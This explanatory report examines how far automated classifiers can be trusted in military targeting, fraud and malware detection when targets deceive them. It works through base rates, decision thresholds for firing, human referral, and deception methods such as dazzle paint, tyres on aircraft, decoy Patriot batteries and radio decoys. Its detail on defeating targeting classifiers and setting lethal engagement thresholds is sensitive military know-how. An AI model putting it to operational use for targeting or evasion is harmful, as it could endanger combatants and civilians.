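# How far automated classification can be trusted when targets deceive and conditions change

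## What automated classification is and why an opponent makes it harder

Automated classification is the use of machines to sort objects into categories. A classifier takes data about an object, such as a camera image, a radar echo or the contents of a computer file, and returns a category, usually with a score for how strongly the data favour it. Armed forces use classifiers to tell missiles from aircraft and rocket launchers from lorries. Banks use them to detect fraudulent payments, and makers of security software use them to detect malicious programs.

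A machine that sorts parcels by postcode has no opponent, but a launcher's crew wants the launcher to pass for a lorry, and a thief wants a payment to pass for the cardholder's own. Both can watch what happens and try something else the next day. This undermines the usual measure of a classifier, its error rate on a set of test examples, because that rate is a guide to future performance only as long as future objects resemble the examples.

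### From the camera to the action

Suppose a drone films a vehicle driving along a road, and software has to label the vehicle as a mobile rocket launcher or as something harmless. The camera turns light into a grid of brightness values. From several kilometres away, the vehicle may fill only a few dozen pixels. Haze, vibration and video compression each remove some detail, and later processing cannot restore detail missing from the image.

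The software then searches the picture for regions that might contain a vehicle and drops the rest. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach in radar work to a three-stage design that Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed in 1993. A pre-screening stage discards obvious background, a discrimination stage separates real targets from natural clutter, and a classification stage names the type. If pre-screening discards a launcher, the launcher never gets a score, and the operator has nothing on the screen to question.

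For each remaining region, the classifier computes features, which are numbers that summarise the object. In older systems, engineers chose features such as length, outline and texture. A neural network learns its features from labelled images, and often nobody can say what a given feature represents. Learned features may measure the wrong thing. If most launchers in the training images stood on bare earth and most lorries on asphalt, the network can use the colour of the ground to separate them, which misleads it when a launcher is on a paved road. Zhou and colleagues give such correlations, which are specific to the dataset, as one reason radar models lose accuracy when conditions change.

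The network then scores each category. In a common design it produces one raw value per category, raises the constant *e* to the power of each value, and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the scores add up to 1. Raw values of 4 for "launcher", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "bus" give scores of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the vehicle is a fire engine with a ladder on its roof, and it produces the same raw values because the list has no category for fire engines, the scores still add up to 1 and "launcher" still gets 0.84. The score ranks the listed categories against one another and is not, by itself, the probability that a launcher is on the road.

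The system turns the score into a label by comparing it with a threshold, and raises an alarm or acts if the score is higher. The same fire engine is labelled a launcher at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Somebody chose the threshold in advance by weighing missed launchers against harmless vehicles hit, perhaps with other terrain in mind.

Other software combines the label with position, movement and intelligence reports, then recommends an action, such as watching the vehicle, putting it on a list or assigning a weapon to it. Uncertainty can be lost at this step. The screen may show a red box and the word "launcher" but leave out the 0.84 score and the fact that the classifier had no label for fire engines. A person or the weapon then acts, possibly minutes later, when a different vehicle may be in the same place. Even if the label is correct, an attack may be unlawful, because its lawfulness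 also depends on the expected harm to civilians, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

### Counting the errors

Whatever happens inside the chain, an object ends up in one of four boxes.

| | The object is a real target | The object is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The system raises an alarm** | True positive | False positive: a harmless object labelled as a target |
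| **The system raises no alarm** | False negative: a real target labelled as harmless or missed | True negative |

Published figures divide these counts by different totals, so a reader has to check the denominator. The false-alarm rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of harmless objects. Precision is the share of alarms that are real targets. It also depends on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all objects that pass through the classifier. Where launchers are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Accuracy, the share of all objects labelled correctly, is an even worse guide when targets are rare. If one vehicle in 2,000 is a launcher, a program that labels every vehicle harmless is 99.95 per cent accurate.

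Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the vehicles it scores near 0.8 are launchers. Calibration is a property of groups, so nobody can check it on a single vehicle. It also often fails to carry over to new settings. A classifier calibrated on a training ground where half the vehicles were launchers will be overconfident on a motorway, where launchers are much rarer. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a classifier and the data it processes in use.

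### Fifty years of target recognition

Most of these ideas are older than modern AI. Engineers worked out many of them on synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from the echoes that a moving antenna collects and so works at night and through cloud. Zhou and colleagues divide the history of target recognition in such images into four stages, starting with the 1978 launch of Seasat-A, the first satellite to carry such a radar.

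Until the 1990s, researchers mainly modelled the physics and statistics of radar echoes. Their lasting product was the constant-false-alarm-rate detector, which slides a window across the image, estimates the background around each point and sets that point's threshold to match. This keeps the false-alarm rate steady over both calm and rough sea. In the second stage, which lasted into the 2010s, engineers designed features by hand and fed them to simple learning programs. MSTAR, a US collection of 14,557 airborne radar images of ten types of vehicle, gave them a common test when it was released in 1996. They soon distinguished standard operating conditions, where test images resemble the training images, from extended ones, where the viewing angle, the vehicle's configuration or the sensor setting differs.

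Neural networks that learn their own features became the dominant method in the 2010s. Since about 2020, researchers have been building physical knowledge back into them and training them on much larger collections, partly because the purely data-driven models performed poorly under extended conditions. One recent collection has 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types.

Progress on the older benchmarks looks almost complete. Zhou and colleagues report that results on SSDD, a collection of ship images, rose from 78.8 per cent in 2017 to 99.6 per cent in 2024 on a standard summary score for detection. They take this as a sign that the benchmark has little room left to show improvement, and add that nobody has systematically verified how well the models perform under bad weather, occlusion and deformation. A single summary score also doesn't show the balance between missed targets and false alarms.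 Early evaluations were more informative in one respect. Novak, who worked on the 1993 system, reported detection of camouflaged and uncamouflaged targets separately.

### Noise, change and deception

A classifier's errors come from noise, change or deception, and the radar detector with its sliding window is exposed to all three. Noise in radar images includes speckle, a grainy pattern that comes from the way the echoes add up. Speckle varies from image to image with no relation to the detector's weaknesses, and the adaptive threshold copes with it. Change occurs at the edge of a city or in a crowded harbour, where the background varies abruptly, the statistical model stops fitting, and performance drops. It can do great damage, but nobody directs it at the detector. Deception is deliberate action to cause a wrong classification, by someone who has looked for the conditions in which the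 detector fails. For example, a crew that understands the detector can park beside strong reflectors such as metal containers, which raise the estimate of the background and therefore the threshold, so the detector may miss the vehicle.

Official and technical lists of what causes failures tend to mix enemy action with other causes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed enemy cyber attacks alongside human error, malfunctions and coding errors. Human Rights Watch (2023) found a similar list in the revised version. Zhou and colleagues put camouflage under "environmental conditions", next to occlusion, and deal with jamming elsewhere. Mixing them is harmless in a checklist, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to predict an error rate, because the other side can use more camouflage once it works.

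The average error rate is the sum, over all situations *x*, of *p(x)* times *e(x)*, where *p(x)* is how often the situation occurs and *e(x)* is how often the classifier errs in it. In an invented example, a classifier misses 1 per cent of launchers in the open and 90 per cent of those half under trees, and one launcher in a hundred in the test is half under trees. The average miss rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 90, or about 1.9 per cent.

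If the test differs from real use only by noise, the mix of situations stays the same and the miss rate remains 1.9 per cent. A test with 1,000 launchers would usually come within a percentage point of that. If the fighting moves into wooded country, where one launcher in ten happens to stand under trees, the miss rate rises to 9.9 per cent. A tester who had recorded the two situations separately could have predicted this by changing their weights, but only for situations the test included. If the crews then learn that the classifier tends to miss launchers under trees, and all park there, the miss rate approaches 90 per cent even though the classifier is the same. The opponent now chooses *x*, so the relevant figure is the largest *e(x)* the opponent can bring about, not the average.

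That worst case is an upper limit, because crews do not know the classifier perfectly, trees are not always nearby, and hiding takes time that a crew would rather spend firing. The real figure lies between the average and that limit. It depends on what the opponent knows, what resources it has and what it has had time to try, none of which a laboratory test can measure.

Changing conditions and deception can look alike at first. An army that moves its rockets on civilian lorries because it has run out of military ones changes the data without meaning to fool anyone. The difference shows after engineers retrain the classifier, because a deceiver then looks for another way to fool it, while an army that is only short of lorries does not.

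Malware and fraud detection have the same structure. The object is a file or a payment. The features are the instructions a program contains, or the amount, place and device of a purchase. The action is to quarantine the file or block the payment. Malware writers can often test their programs against a commercial detector before releasing them, while few launcher crews get a similar chance. But defenders against malware and fraud frequently learn the truth later, when an analyst takes a file apart or a cardholder disputes a payment, so they can count their errors over years, which is often impossible after an air strike.

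### Who acts on the label

The harm a wrong label does depends on what must happen before it leads to action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes decision-support systems as tools that flag information, forecast events or recommend actions, while a person decides whether to attack. With these systems, a false positive does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. But people can follow such advice even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias.

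If a weapon fires unless a person vetoes it, an operator who does nothing lets it fire. To prevent a mistaken attack, the operator has to notice the error and intervene in the time available, which in air defence may be seconds. The Pentagon calls such weapons operator-supervised and counts them as autonomous. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces its definition, which covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

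Other weapons attack without anyone approving the individual target or having a chance to veto it. Israel's Harpy drone, from the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar emitters on its own, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says it is arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's standard. With such weapons, the last human judgement comes before launch and concerns an area, a period and a type of target. The person making that judgement must rely on a general estimate of how often the classifier errs, and deception can make that estimate badly wrong.

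The same weapon can operate with different levels of human involvement. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator orders each engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun use the Patriot to argue that the boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons depends on configuration and orders. Anduril, a US arms maker, markets its Altius drone with an operator who supervises and can step in, but the operator must approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security.

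Automated classification can make it unclear whether a weapon is semi-autonomous. The Pentagon treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks, the link between each tank and the operator's choice depends on what the software recognises.

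Diplomats have met the same problem in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that delegates argued in 2025 over whether the definition should include "identify" alongside "select and engage". The chair later restored the word, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the group treats a formation that personnel have picked out themselves as a specific group of targets. The group still considers a weapon autonomous if personnel give it only a category and it determines which objects belong to that category and attacks them.

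## From a score to an action: thresholds, base rates and the cost of errors

An operator who receives an alarm wants to know how likely the object is to be a real target. The classifier's detection rate is a different probability, the share of real targets that set off an alarm. Bayes' rule can convert the detection rate into the probability the operator needs, but only if the base rate is known.

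### How many alarms are real

Let *d* be the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate. Of all objects, a share *b* × *d* are real targets that set off an alarm, and a share (1 − *b*) × *f* are harmless objects that set one off. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 objects, 20 of which are launchers, with a classifier that detects 90 per cent of launchers and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of other objects. The classifier finds 18 launchers and raises 49 false alarms, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 27 per cent. With 200 launchers among the 1,000 objects, the same classifier would have a precision of 82 per cent, and with two launchers, 3 per cent. A precision measured in a trial therefore applies only where targets are about as common as they were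 in the trial.

The calculation is easier in odds. Before the alarm, the odds that an object is a launcher are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An alarm multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, *d*/*f*, which is 18 here. The new odds are 18 to 49, which is a probability of 27 per cent, as before.

Computer security met this problem early because almost all network activity is harmless. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day, about 20 of them traces of break-ins. A detector that caught every trace and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000 would have a precision of about two thirds. If it caught only 70 per cent of the traces, precision would still be 58 per cent. But if it caught them all and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in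 1,000, precision would fall to 2 per cent. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness far more than the detection rate does. He expected a security officer who received mostly false alarms to start ignoring them all. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, but the conclusion holds wherever targets are that rare.

### Adding decoys

Now suppose the launchers' owner puts out 60 decoys, each with a 0.8 probability of fooling the classifier. On average they add 48 false alarms. This raises the total to 115 alarms, of which 18 are real, and precision falls to about 16 per cent. The classifier still detects 90 per cent of launchers and still raises false alarms on 5 per cent of lorries and buses, so repeating its original test would not reveal the problem. If the attacker fires at every alarm and never misses, each launcher destroyed now takes an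 average of 6.4 shots, up from 3.7.

Raising the threshold can screen out most ordinary objects yet still let through most decoys, because decoys score nearly as high as launchers. For example, a stricter setting might detect 70 per cent of launchers and raise false alarms on only 0.5 per cent of ordinary objects, but still accept 65 per cent of the decoys.

| Setting | Launchers found | False alarms, ordinary objects | False alarms, decoys | Precision |
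|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, no decoys | 18 | 49 | 0 | 27% |
| Original threshold, 60 decoys | 18 | 49 | 48 | 16% |
| Stricter threshold, no decoys | 14 | 5 | 0 | 74% |
| Stricter threshold, 60 decoys | 14 | 5 | 39 | 24% |

The stricter setting removes nine in ten of the ordinary false alarms but fewer than one in five of those from decoys, and it loses four launchers. An alarm does very little to distinguish a launcher from a decoy. With 20 launchers and 60 decoys, 25 per cent of the launcher-like objects are real. At the original threshold, the classifier flags 90 per cent of launchers and 80 per cent of decoys, so an alarm raises the probability that such an object is real only from 25 to 27 per cent. To tell launchers from decoys, the attacker needs another measurement on which they differ, such as heat.

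### When to act

Whether a precision of 16 or 27 per cent is too low depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a real target, C_FP the cost of acting against a harmless object and C_FN the cost of leaving a real target alone. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

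*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a wrong strike is relative to a missed launcher. It is 0.9 if a wrong strike is nine times as bad, and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad.

Acting can therefore be right even when the object is probably harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. He assumes that refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and that refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 per cent of it. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23 per cent, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4 per cent.

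Costs also vary between military targets. A strike on a decoy in an empty field wastes a missile, and a strike on a bus kills its passengers, but each appears in an error table as one false positive. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In a widely used German credit dataset, refusing a good customer has a cost and refusing a bad one has none, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. A military staff would make a similar mistake if it counted the price of the missile only when the missile hit the wrong object. The missile is used up whatever it hits, and counting its price in both cases raises the threshold.

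Ralston's *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (1999) applied the cost rule to air defence. It combined four sources of evidence about an unknown aircraft: its reply to an electronic friend-or-foe query (IFF), a visual sighting, automatic recognition by other sensors, and reports from a data network. All the performance figures were invented. The paper's useful result is that the sensors alone determine how the possible combinations of readings rank, from most hostile to most friendly, and the costs and base rate alone determine where in that ranking firing becomes justified.

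In his first case, nine in ten aircraft are friendly and the worst error is to label a friend "hostile", the label that normally leads to firing. The system therefore uses that label only when the readings are at least 81 times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. Multiplying the initial odds of an enemy, 1 to 9, by 81 gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. Under this rule the system labels only 0.06 per cent of friends "hostile", but also only 13 per cent of enemies. It labels most of the other enemies "unknown, assume enemy".

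Ralston then raised the share of friends to 99 per cent, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign. When all four sources indicate an enemy, the likelihood ratio is 270, and odds of 1 to 99 become 270 to 99. The probability that the aircraft is hostile is then 73 per cent, still below the 90 per cent threshold. So no combination of readings justifies firing, and the policy with the lowest expected loss is never to engage.

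### Planned strikes and self-defence

In a planned strike, the drone can often stay overhead and look again if the first picture is doubtful. Holding fire delays the strike or, at worst, lets the launcher escape. An escaped launcher may be used to kill people later, but that harm is uncertain and there may be another chance to prevent it. A wrong strike kills people at once and cannot be undone. C_FP is therefore usually the larger cost, and the threshold should be high.

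A ship under missile attack may have time for only one look at an approaching object. Suppose the ship has 200 people aboard, a missile it doesn't shoot at has a one-in-four chance of killing them all, and any object that isn't a missile is a friendly fighter with a crew of two. Counting only lives, the expected loss from not firing at a missile (C_FN) is 50, and the loss from shooting down a fighter (C_FP) is 2. The ship should therefore fire if the probability of a missile exceeds 2/52, or about 4 per cent. Among objects at that threshold, it would shoot down 25 friendly fighters for every missile it stopped. A threshold this low makes friendly fire more likely even though the sensors are no worse and the crew follows the rule correctly.

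The threshold also depends on who else might be in the air. If the object could be an airliner with 200 people aboard, the threshold rises to 200/250, or 80 per cent, even though the missile is just as dangerous. A crew trained for war in an empty ocean therefore needs a higher threshold under a civil air route.

Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire, reflect this reasoning. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a report to the US Congress on friendly fire, contrasts the defence of an aircraft carrier with the defence of a large area. During hostilities, the US Navy assumed that an aircraft approaching a carrier was hostile unless it could prove otherwise, because a single attacker that got through could disable the ship. NATO planned to defend Europe with several layers of fighters and missiles. An intruder that passed one layer would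 meet the next, so defenders could treat an unknown aircraft as possibly friendly until they had evidence that it was hostile. A tank crew's situation is more like the carrier's, because the tank that fires first has a large advantage and the crew's lives are at stake.

Training data fit this account. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, tank crews in US exercises fired on their own side less often as the range shortened and identification became easier, but very often again at the shortest ranges. In air-defence training, the crews of the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors. Close combat is also more confusing, so these exercises do not show how much of the increase comes from a lower threshold and how much from poorer identification. Gunners who had just come under simulated attack were also much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, as if a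 single attack had raised the base rate of enemy aircraft.

In Ralston's last case, the base rate rises so that half the aircraft are hostile, and labelling an enemy "friend" becomes as bad as labelling a friend "hostile". With both changes, many more combinations of readings lead to firing. By his formula, the higher base rate alone would cut the required likelihood ratio from 81 to 9.

An army's total losses are lowest under rules for opening fire that still allow some friendly fire. The Defense Science Board (1996), which advises the Pentagon, drew one curve for losses to friendly fire, which rise as the rules loosen, and another for losses to the enemy, which fall. Their sum is lowest between the strictest and loosest rules. Better identification lowers that minimum and lets a commander use looser rules. The board adds that commanders never have these curves to hand and must rely on judgement.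 The curves also leave out civilians, and counting those whom looser rules would kill would move the best point towards stricter rules.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Besides acting or holding back, the system can decline to label the object, and in many applications a person then decides. Chow (1970) analysed this reject option in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. If every error carries a penalty of 1 and every rejection a penalty of *c*, the best rule is to label the object a target when *p* is above 1 − *c*, label it harmless when *p* is below *c*, and reject it in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the system rejects objects with *p* between 0.2 and 0.8. At *c* = 0.5 the rejection band vanishes, because a random guess has the same expected penalty as a rejection.

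When the two errors have different costs, the same comparison gives a referral band from C_R/C_FN to 1 − C_R/C_FP, where C_R is the cost of a referral, including the errors the person will make. Take a planned strike in which a wrong attack costs 9, a miss costs 1 and a referral costs 0.3. The system can dismiss objects whose probability of being a target is below 0.3 and act on those above about 0.97, but a person has to review the rest. On the ship, a referral also takes time, during which the missile keeps approaching. If a referral there costs more than about two lives on average, the band closes and the system must choose between firing and holding fire.

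Rejection lowers the error rate by leaving more objects without a label. When Ralston capped each of the two worst mistakes, labelling a friend "hostile" and labelling an enemy "friend", at 1 per cent, even mediocre sensors could meet the limit, but they left a large share of the aircraft unlabelled. Somebody still has to deal with the unlabelled objects. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm in the launcher example, 67 alarms take 5.6 hours. The decoys raise that to 9.6 hours, even if no missile is fired at them, and a launcher may have moved by then.

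Fraud teams also have limited time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) describes a system that predicts how likely each analyst is to err on a case, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. The system cut that cost by 8.4 per cent on average. The teams consisted of nine synthetic analysts, so the gain with real people, who tire and get used to false alarms, is uncertain.

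*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons to reject a case. One is ambiguity, for example when a launcher and a lorry look the same under a tarpaulin. More training images do not help if the picture lacks the detail that separates them. The other is novelty, when an object is unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity but can fail on novelty, because a strange object may still get a high score. The fire engine that scored 0.84 as a launcher would pass a limit of 0.8, and no person would see it. A separate filter that measures how far an object lies from the training data might stop the fire engine. A good decoy could pass both checks, because it resembles the launchers in the training data and gets a similar score.

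### What the opponent can change

The cost rule and the reject option both need *p*, and a score can be used as *p* only if the classifier is well calibrated for the place where it operates. If only the base rate has changed, Elkan proves that the score can be corrected exactly by converting it to odds, multiplying by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. On the training ground where half the vehicles were launchers, a well-calibrated score of 0.84 means odds of 5.25 to 1. Among 1,000 objects with 20 launchers, the base-rate odds are 1 to 49, so the same score means odds of 5.25 to 49, or a probability of about 10 per cent.

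This correction assumes that launchers and harmless objects still look as they did in the training data. New terrain can make this assumption false, and decoys are designed to. An analyst who treated the 60 decoys as ordinary objects would calculate that the base rate had fallen from 20 in 1,000 to 20 in 1,060, and would predict a precision of 26 per cent. The true figure is 16 per cent, because a decoy is 16 times as likely as an ordinary object to set off the alarm.

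The analyst may not know the number of launchers either. Ralston expected intelligence staff to estimate the ratio of friends to enemies before a battle. He thought sensor performance would be even harder to estimate, since nobody can measure it in every relevant situation, and suggested a panel of experts as a stopgap. An opponent can distort both estimates. Suppose the analyst sees 115 alarms among 1,060 objects, trusts the tested rates of 90 and 5 per cent, and does not know that decoys are present. The analyst would infer that there are about 73 launchers and that precision is 57 per cent. Because the decoys raise the apparent precision while lowering the real one, a commander with a threshold of 0.5 would now attack, even though fewer than one in six of the targets would be real launchers.

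Even banks, which learn from disputed payments, can only partly correct such mistakes, because disputes arrive late and a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was legitimate. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) therefore proposes relying on completed random audits and leaving a case with analysts when the results do not support automation. To run the same check, an army would have to inspect a random sample of the objects up close, including those that raised no alarm, on ground the enemy may hold.

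## How targets deceive classifiers

A launcher crew can hide its launcher, set out dummies, transmit false signals, or paint the launcher in a pattern computed to defeat image recognition. Its choice depends partly on what it knows about the enemy's software. A camouflage net helps even a crew that knows nothing about it, but computing a pattern requires a copy of the classifier or a similar one. Each method takes time, uses money or restricts movement, and game theory offers a rough way to predict when a crew will accept those drawbacks.

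### Classification as a game

An ordinary learning program looks for the rule that makes the fewest serious errors on a fixed set of examples. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) drops the assumption that the examples stay fixed. It models spam filtering as a game in which the spammer loses something with every change to a message and gains something from every message that gets through. The spammer knows the filter, finds the changes that will get a message past it with the smallest loss, and makes them if the gain is larger. The filter's designer can do the same calculation, and can treat a harmless-looking message as more suspect if a spammer could have made it from an obvious piece of spam with little loss. In the paper's experiments, a filter adjusted this way did much better against such a spammer than an ordinary one.

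Dalvi's spammer doesn't expect the designer's adjustment, so the designer moves last. Later models have the designer move first. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, treat the designer as a leader who commits to a rule and the spammer as a follower who responds to it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) use the same order in *Strategic Classification*. This order suits a drone whose software stays the same for weeks while crews test ways to deceive it.

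Let *h* be the rule, *V* the value to the crew of a "harmless" label, and *c(x, x′)* the cost of changing the launcher's appearance from *x* to *x′*. The crew picks the *x′* that maximises

*V* × [*h(x′)* = harmless] − *c(x, x′)*

where the bracket is 1 if the rule labels *x′* harmless and 0 if it doesn't. The designer should choose the *h* with the lowest expected cost of errors on the altered appearances, not on the original ones.

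The rule that works best on old images can be the worse choice once targets respond to it. Suppose a designer can classify vehicles either by their paint or by the length of their chassis. On images taken before any crew knew of the classifier, the paint rule misses 5 per cent of launchers and the length rule misses 15 per cent, with equally many false alarms. Repainting takes a crew one hour, disguising the length takes 50, and a crew will work up to ten hours to escape notice. Every crew would therefore repaint if the designer chose the paint rule, and the classifier would miss nearly all the launchers. The designer should commit to the length rule, because no crew would find the disguise worthwhile and the miss rate would stay at 15 per cent.

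Deception also changes the best threshold. Suppose each hour of work lowers a launcher's score by 0.01, again up to ten hours. A launcher that would have scored 0.89 can then score 0.79 and escape a threshold of 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 catches every launcher with an original score above 0.8, but it also flags lorries that score between 0.7 and 0.8, which puts their drivers at higher risk of attack even though they have deceived nobody.

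A decoy's owner wants the classifier to label it a target. Setting out a decoy is worthwhile if *q* × *W* is greater than its cost, where *q* is the probability that it draws a missile and *W* is what the wasted missile is worth to the owner. If a decoy costs $20,000 and a wasted missile is worth $1 million, the owner breaks even when *q* is 2 per cent, so even a decoy that rarely draws a missile can be worth setting out.

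All these models assume that each side knows the other's costs, and the later ones also assume that the target knows the classification rule. In practice, a launcher crew mostly has to guess how the software works, and the crew's opponent doesn't know how much effort the crew will put into deception.

### Concealment

Concealment acts on the sensor and on pre-screening. A launcher under a net or a bridge gives the camera little to record, so pre-screening may drop it as background. The crew has to know which kinds of sensor the enemy uses and from what positions, but not how the software works. Nets and branches are cheap. The main drawback is that a launcher can't fire or drive while hidden, and once it moves it is usually easier to find. Concealment also fails if another sensor picks up something the net doesn't block, such as the heat of an engine. Manufacturers have responded with covers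 that work against several kinds of sensor. Huaqin Technology, a Chinese company, markets camouflage against radar, infrared and visible light, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*.

A target can also stay in full view and hide only the features that identify it. In 2023 observers noticed old tyres on the wings of Russian military aircraft. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that such tyres make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft, but she gave no error rates.

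In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian army lorries painted with bold white stripes. Ukraine was using drones, including the US-made Hornet, to hunt lorries up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified at least two patterns, zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls, both covering most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. The name "dazzle" comes from British naval camouflage of 1917, which made it harder for a submarine crew to judge a ship's course and speed. The Russian paint is meant to throw off AI-enabled drones, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone computed the patterns to defeat a particular classifier.

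If stripes on lorries fool classifiers, they probably do so because they are unfamiliar. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the stripes push the lorries "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the images the classifier learned from. A classifier that accepts only close matches is easier to fool this way, but accepting only close matches also protects civilians. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that a classifier trained on military buses should not label school buses as military.

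Nobody has published a comparison of losses among striped and plain lorries. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026) reports that an open-source monitoring group located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. Most of those strikes probably happened before the lorries were painted, and a list of strikes excludes lorries that drones overlooked.

The stripes' drawback is that people notice them. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian military technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every drone strike. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, quoted by Lrytas, thinks the paint would have only a slight psychological effect on an operator targeting such a lorry, and that an operator with a thermal camera might not see the stripes at all. Newdick adds that engineers could train a drone to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks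 similar.

But these objections apply mainly once a person is looking at the lorry. Newdick suspects that the painters want to avoid detection earlier, while the software searches by itself. RFE/RL describes a Hornet operator choosing among objects that the software may have flagged, perhaps while supervising several drones. Such an operator may never look at a lorry that the software did not flag. Humphreys' group at the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory notes in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that remote operators still fly the drones, and expects such disguises to become common as software takes over more of the work.

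### Decoys

A decoy deceives a classifier by presenting the features of a real target. Its builders have to know how much detail the enemy's sensors can resolve and what the enemy looks for. The law of war generally permits decoys as a ruse, so an attacker has to expect them.

Two US air-defence officers, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe how Ukraine protects its Patriot batteries with decoys made of painted wood, metal and parts from broken equipment. The decoys look real from a drone's altitude. Closer inspection can expose them, but Russia often can't inspect them closely because jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap drones with low-resolution video. A Ukrainian team stays near each decoy and moves the fake radar and launchers around. After a strike, people tend to the wreckage, which makes the Russians more confident that they hit something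 real. The real batteries keep their radar and radio emissions to a minimum, so a silent decoy doesn't look suspicious.

By May 2025, Russian officials had claimed that Russia destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and later that year they claimed as many as five more. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still defending itself with Patriots. The officers take this to show that the decoys work. Some of the claims must have been false, but propaganda, double counting or damage that crews later repaired could also explain the mismatch. The number of decoys that Russia attacked is not public.

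Analysts sometimes recognise a decoy when they study video of the strike. By then the attacker has used its weapons, and the real battery has had time to fire or move. A decoy fails if the enemy recognises it before attacking, or if it stays still for so long that nobody believes it is real.

Decoy materials are cheap, but using decoys takes people and permission. In the late 1980s the US Army had inflatable vehicles that could make a platoon of four tanks look like eight. Walker Mills, a US Marine captain writing in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, cites an officer's research from the time that found most units kept them sealed in the supply room. US Patriot battalions today have no decoys of their own. The two air-defence officers say a battery would in effect need a division or corps commander's approval to use any.

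Decoys can also make an attacker reveal itself. Defense One describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a Chinese training ground, in which the defenders set out dummy guns and imitated the signatures of units and troops. The attackers' sensors and AI-assisted targeting selected the dummies as targets, and the attackers opened fire, giving away their firing positions. The exercise controllers ruled that more than half of the attackers' fire units had been destroyed. The winning commander provided this explanation, and the exercise doesn't show how the same attackers would have done against a defence without dummies.

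### False electronic signals

False signals affect both the sensor data and the step that combines reports from several sources. A transmitter can make a unit appear where there is none, even before a camera has observed the area. Mills wants the US military to buy small radio decoys that imitate the radios of squads, platoons and companies. He expects them to cost a fraction of the price of real radios because they need far fewer functions. Their makers have to know which signature the enemy searches for. Mills illustrates the threat with Zelenopillya in Ukraine, where Russian artillery destroyed two mechanised battalions after detecting their signals. Larger decoys already exist, including the US ADM-160, which flies more than 500 miles and appears as an aircraft on air-defence radar.

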